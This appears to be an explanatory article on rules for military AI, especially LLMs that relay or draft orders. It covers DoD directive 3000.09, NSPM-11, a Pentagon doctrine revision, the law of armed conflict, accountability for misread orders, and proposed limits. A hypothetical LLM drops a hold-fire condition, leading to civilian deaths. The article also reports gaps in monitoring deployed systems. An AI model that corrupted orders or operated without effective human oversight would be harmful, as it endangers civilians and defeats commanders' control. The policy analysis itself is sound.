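The main American rule, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Department of War summary, people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, and the weapons must have performed well under realistic conditions. The phrase "appropriate levels" does not require a person to approve each strike.

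The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not cover Eagle Two, an unarmed surveillance drone, but it does cover Falcon Six. It may also not cover an LLM that transcribes orders or drafts plans at headquarters, even though a mistake by the LLM can lead to a strike. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the definitions should be updated because people still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

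The directive's text may soon change or may already have changed. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until September, to update the directive and required a review every year. In mid-August, the Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the version of 25 January 2023.

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its targeting doctrine without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the revision, and NDTV carries the story as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revision says that a person currently initiates each action, and predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that fast wars and capable adversaries may require completely autonomous systems. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and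 the need for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. According to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the story, it also warns against relying too heavily on AI output that no person has checked.

A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both accounts can be true, because the official described current practice and the doctrine's chapter is about the future. But the reply covers only formal approval, not how long a person has to decide or what that person sees.

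Senators have proposed a rule that would cover planning software as well as weapons. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Senate's defence bill would forbid using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement. As of June 2026, the bill had not reached the Senate floor and did not define appropriate human judgement.

Rules also need people to apply them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Four said that their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, so they can't offer much assurance that someone will be able to stop it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't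 always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that the office that teaches the principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February. The ten projects can't represent all of the more than 300, and some were at an early stage.

### The law of armed conflict

International law applies whether an order is spoken, typed or generated by a program. Distinction requires attackers to target only military objectives, never civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that reduce civilian harm, and to cancel the attack if the target turns out to be protected. The 1977 Additional Protocol I sets out these rules. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the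 core principles as binding.

A language interface affects each of them. If the software links "the bridge" to the wrong structure, the attacker may hit a civilian object. Proportionality requires comparing the expected civilian harm with the military advantage, which depends on the purpose of the attack, and officers often leave the purpose out of their orders. The duty to verify depends on what is feasible, so an officer who skips the original video has a weaker excuse if the software can show it within ten seconds. A headquarters that has built its schedule around two-second approvals has made verification harder by its own choice.

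Governments disagree about whether these rules are enough. In 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) jointly called for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, and the Secretary-General repeated the call in May 2025. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users can't sufficiently predict, and to restrict the rest. In November 2025, 156 states in the General Assembly's First Committee voted for a resolution urging progress towards negotiations, and five, including the United States and Russia, voted against it. A group of government experts in Geneva was due to report to a review conference in November 2026.

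Most of that debate is about weapons that select their own targets. A treaty of this kind would largely not cover software that only drafts a plan for a person to approve. In a separate 2025 submission to the Secretary-General on military AI, the ICRC asked states to ensure that such tools support human decisions on the use of force and do not replace them.

Allies' policies also describe the human role differently. The Cove identifies three wordings among Australia's coalition partners, all based on the same body of law. In a combined headquarters, an approval might meet the policy of the country supplying the drone but not that of the country whose officer presses the button.

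### Who answers for a misread order?

Suppose the officer tells Falcon Six to attack the tanks but to hold fire if civilians are near. The software drops the condition, the confirmation screen shows only the target and the weapon, and the officer approves an attack that kills civilians. The officer gave the approval, but designers left the condition off the screen, testers never tried a conditional order, and a commander put the tool into service. Drinkall describes the concern that sharing decisions between people and AI creates a "responsibility gap", in which nobody can tell who is answerable.

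The software is certainly not accountable. Freestone points out that people trust one another's messages partly because liars and careless officers risk punishment, guilt and loss of face. A program has none of these incentives and no place in the rank structure.

Criminal law also fits such cases badly. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, though some courts accept recklessness, so an officer who honestly relied on wrong information on a screen would probably not be guilty. Commanders can be liable for crimes that they knew or should have known their subordinates were committing, but a program that drops a condition isn't a subordinate committing a crime. The state remains responsible for what its armed forces do and may owe compensation, but that doesn't identify who should have caught the error. NSPM-11 isn't much help either. According to a summary by the law firm Crowell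 & Moring, its accountability provisions require commanders to keep up with rules on Americans' privacy and civil liberties.

Freestone suggests making staff responsible for misunderstandings so that they verify the software's output before acting on it. This is fair only if they have the time and information to check. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish warns that an operator can be blamed despite having had little control over a system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. An officer who saw that the condition was missing and approved anyway deserves more blame than one whose screen never showed the omission.

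To tell those two cases apart, investigators need the audio, the structured record, what the screen displayed, and how long the officer took to approve, as well as the transcript. After the charge of the Light Brigade, Parliament could read Raglan's written order, but Captain Nolan, who delivered it, had died in the charge, so nobody could ask him what he had meant when he pointed down the valley.

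### Three places to draw the line

People who accept some military use of LLMs disagree about where it should stop:

| Who | Proposed limit | What it would mean for the order to Eagle Two |
|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | Task whole fleets in plain language, provided the human always understands what the system is doing and why | The officer speaks freely, and software plans and coordinates the watch |
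| People familiar with the orchestrator contest, quoted by Bloomberg | Use generative AI only to translate, with humans in the loop | An LLM writes the task record, and other software plans the flight |
| Freestone | Use LLMs only for low-stakes, non-operational tasks | An LLM may help the officer search a database, but doesn't pass on the order |

Donovan wants commanders to express effects, constraints, timing and priorities as they already do with people. He also sets a strict condition, under which an operator with 20 drones would have to know what each one is doing and why, while in the same Defense Innovation Unit announcement he asks for greater speed and tempo. An army would need a test to know whether operators meet this condition. It could, for example, freeze a simulation and ask them to explain each vehicle's current task.

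Limiting generative AI to translation keeps the choice of route or weapon in software that engineers can test more thoroughly. DroneDJ links the demand for this limit to LLMs' tendency to make errors and invent things. A system could adopt both this limit and Donovan's. But filling a gap in an order is itself a planning choice, so the limit works only if the translator leaves gaps for the officer to fill.

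Freestone's limit is incompatible with both. It would bar software agents from issuing orders or dealing directly with command and control systems, except in simulations and tightly controlled tests. Freestone wants a person to approve any agent output that could still lead to action outside the software.

Supporters of faster command object that Freestone's ban gives up the uses that would save the most time in battle, and that an adversary may not be so careful. Whether the ban is justified depends on how often officers would catch a wrong order before it did harm, and nobody has published that rate for any of these systems. The ban would reduce capability for little gain in safety if officers caught nearly all wrong orders, but it would look sensible for anything armed if they missed as many as air traffic controllers do.

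Freestone's limit is also hard to maintain, because the stakes of a task can change after the LLM has finished it. Summarising a patrol report counts as low-stakes work, and Freestone describes errors there as relatively minor in their first-order effects. But if the summary omits the words "might be ours" and a strike planner later reads it, the consequences could be as serious as those of a misread order. An army that adopted this limit would need to track where each summary goes, or require planners to open the original report before using a summary.
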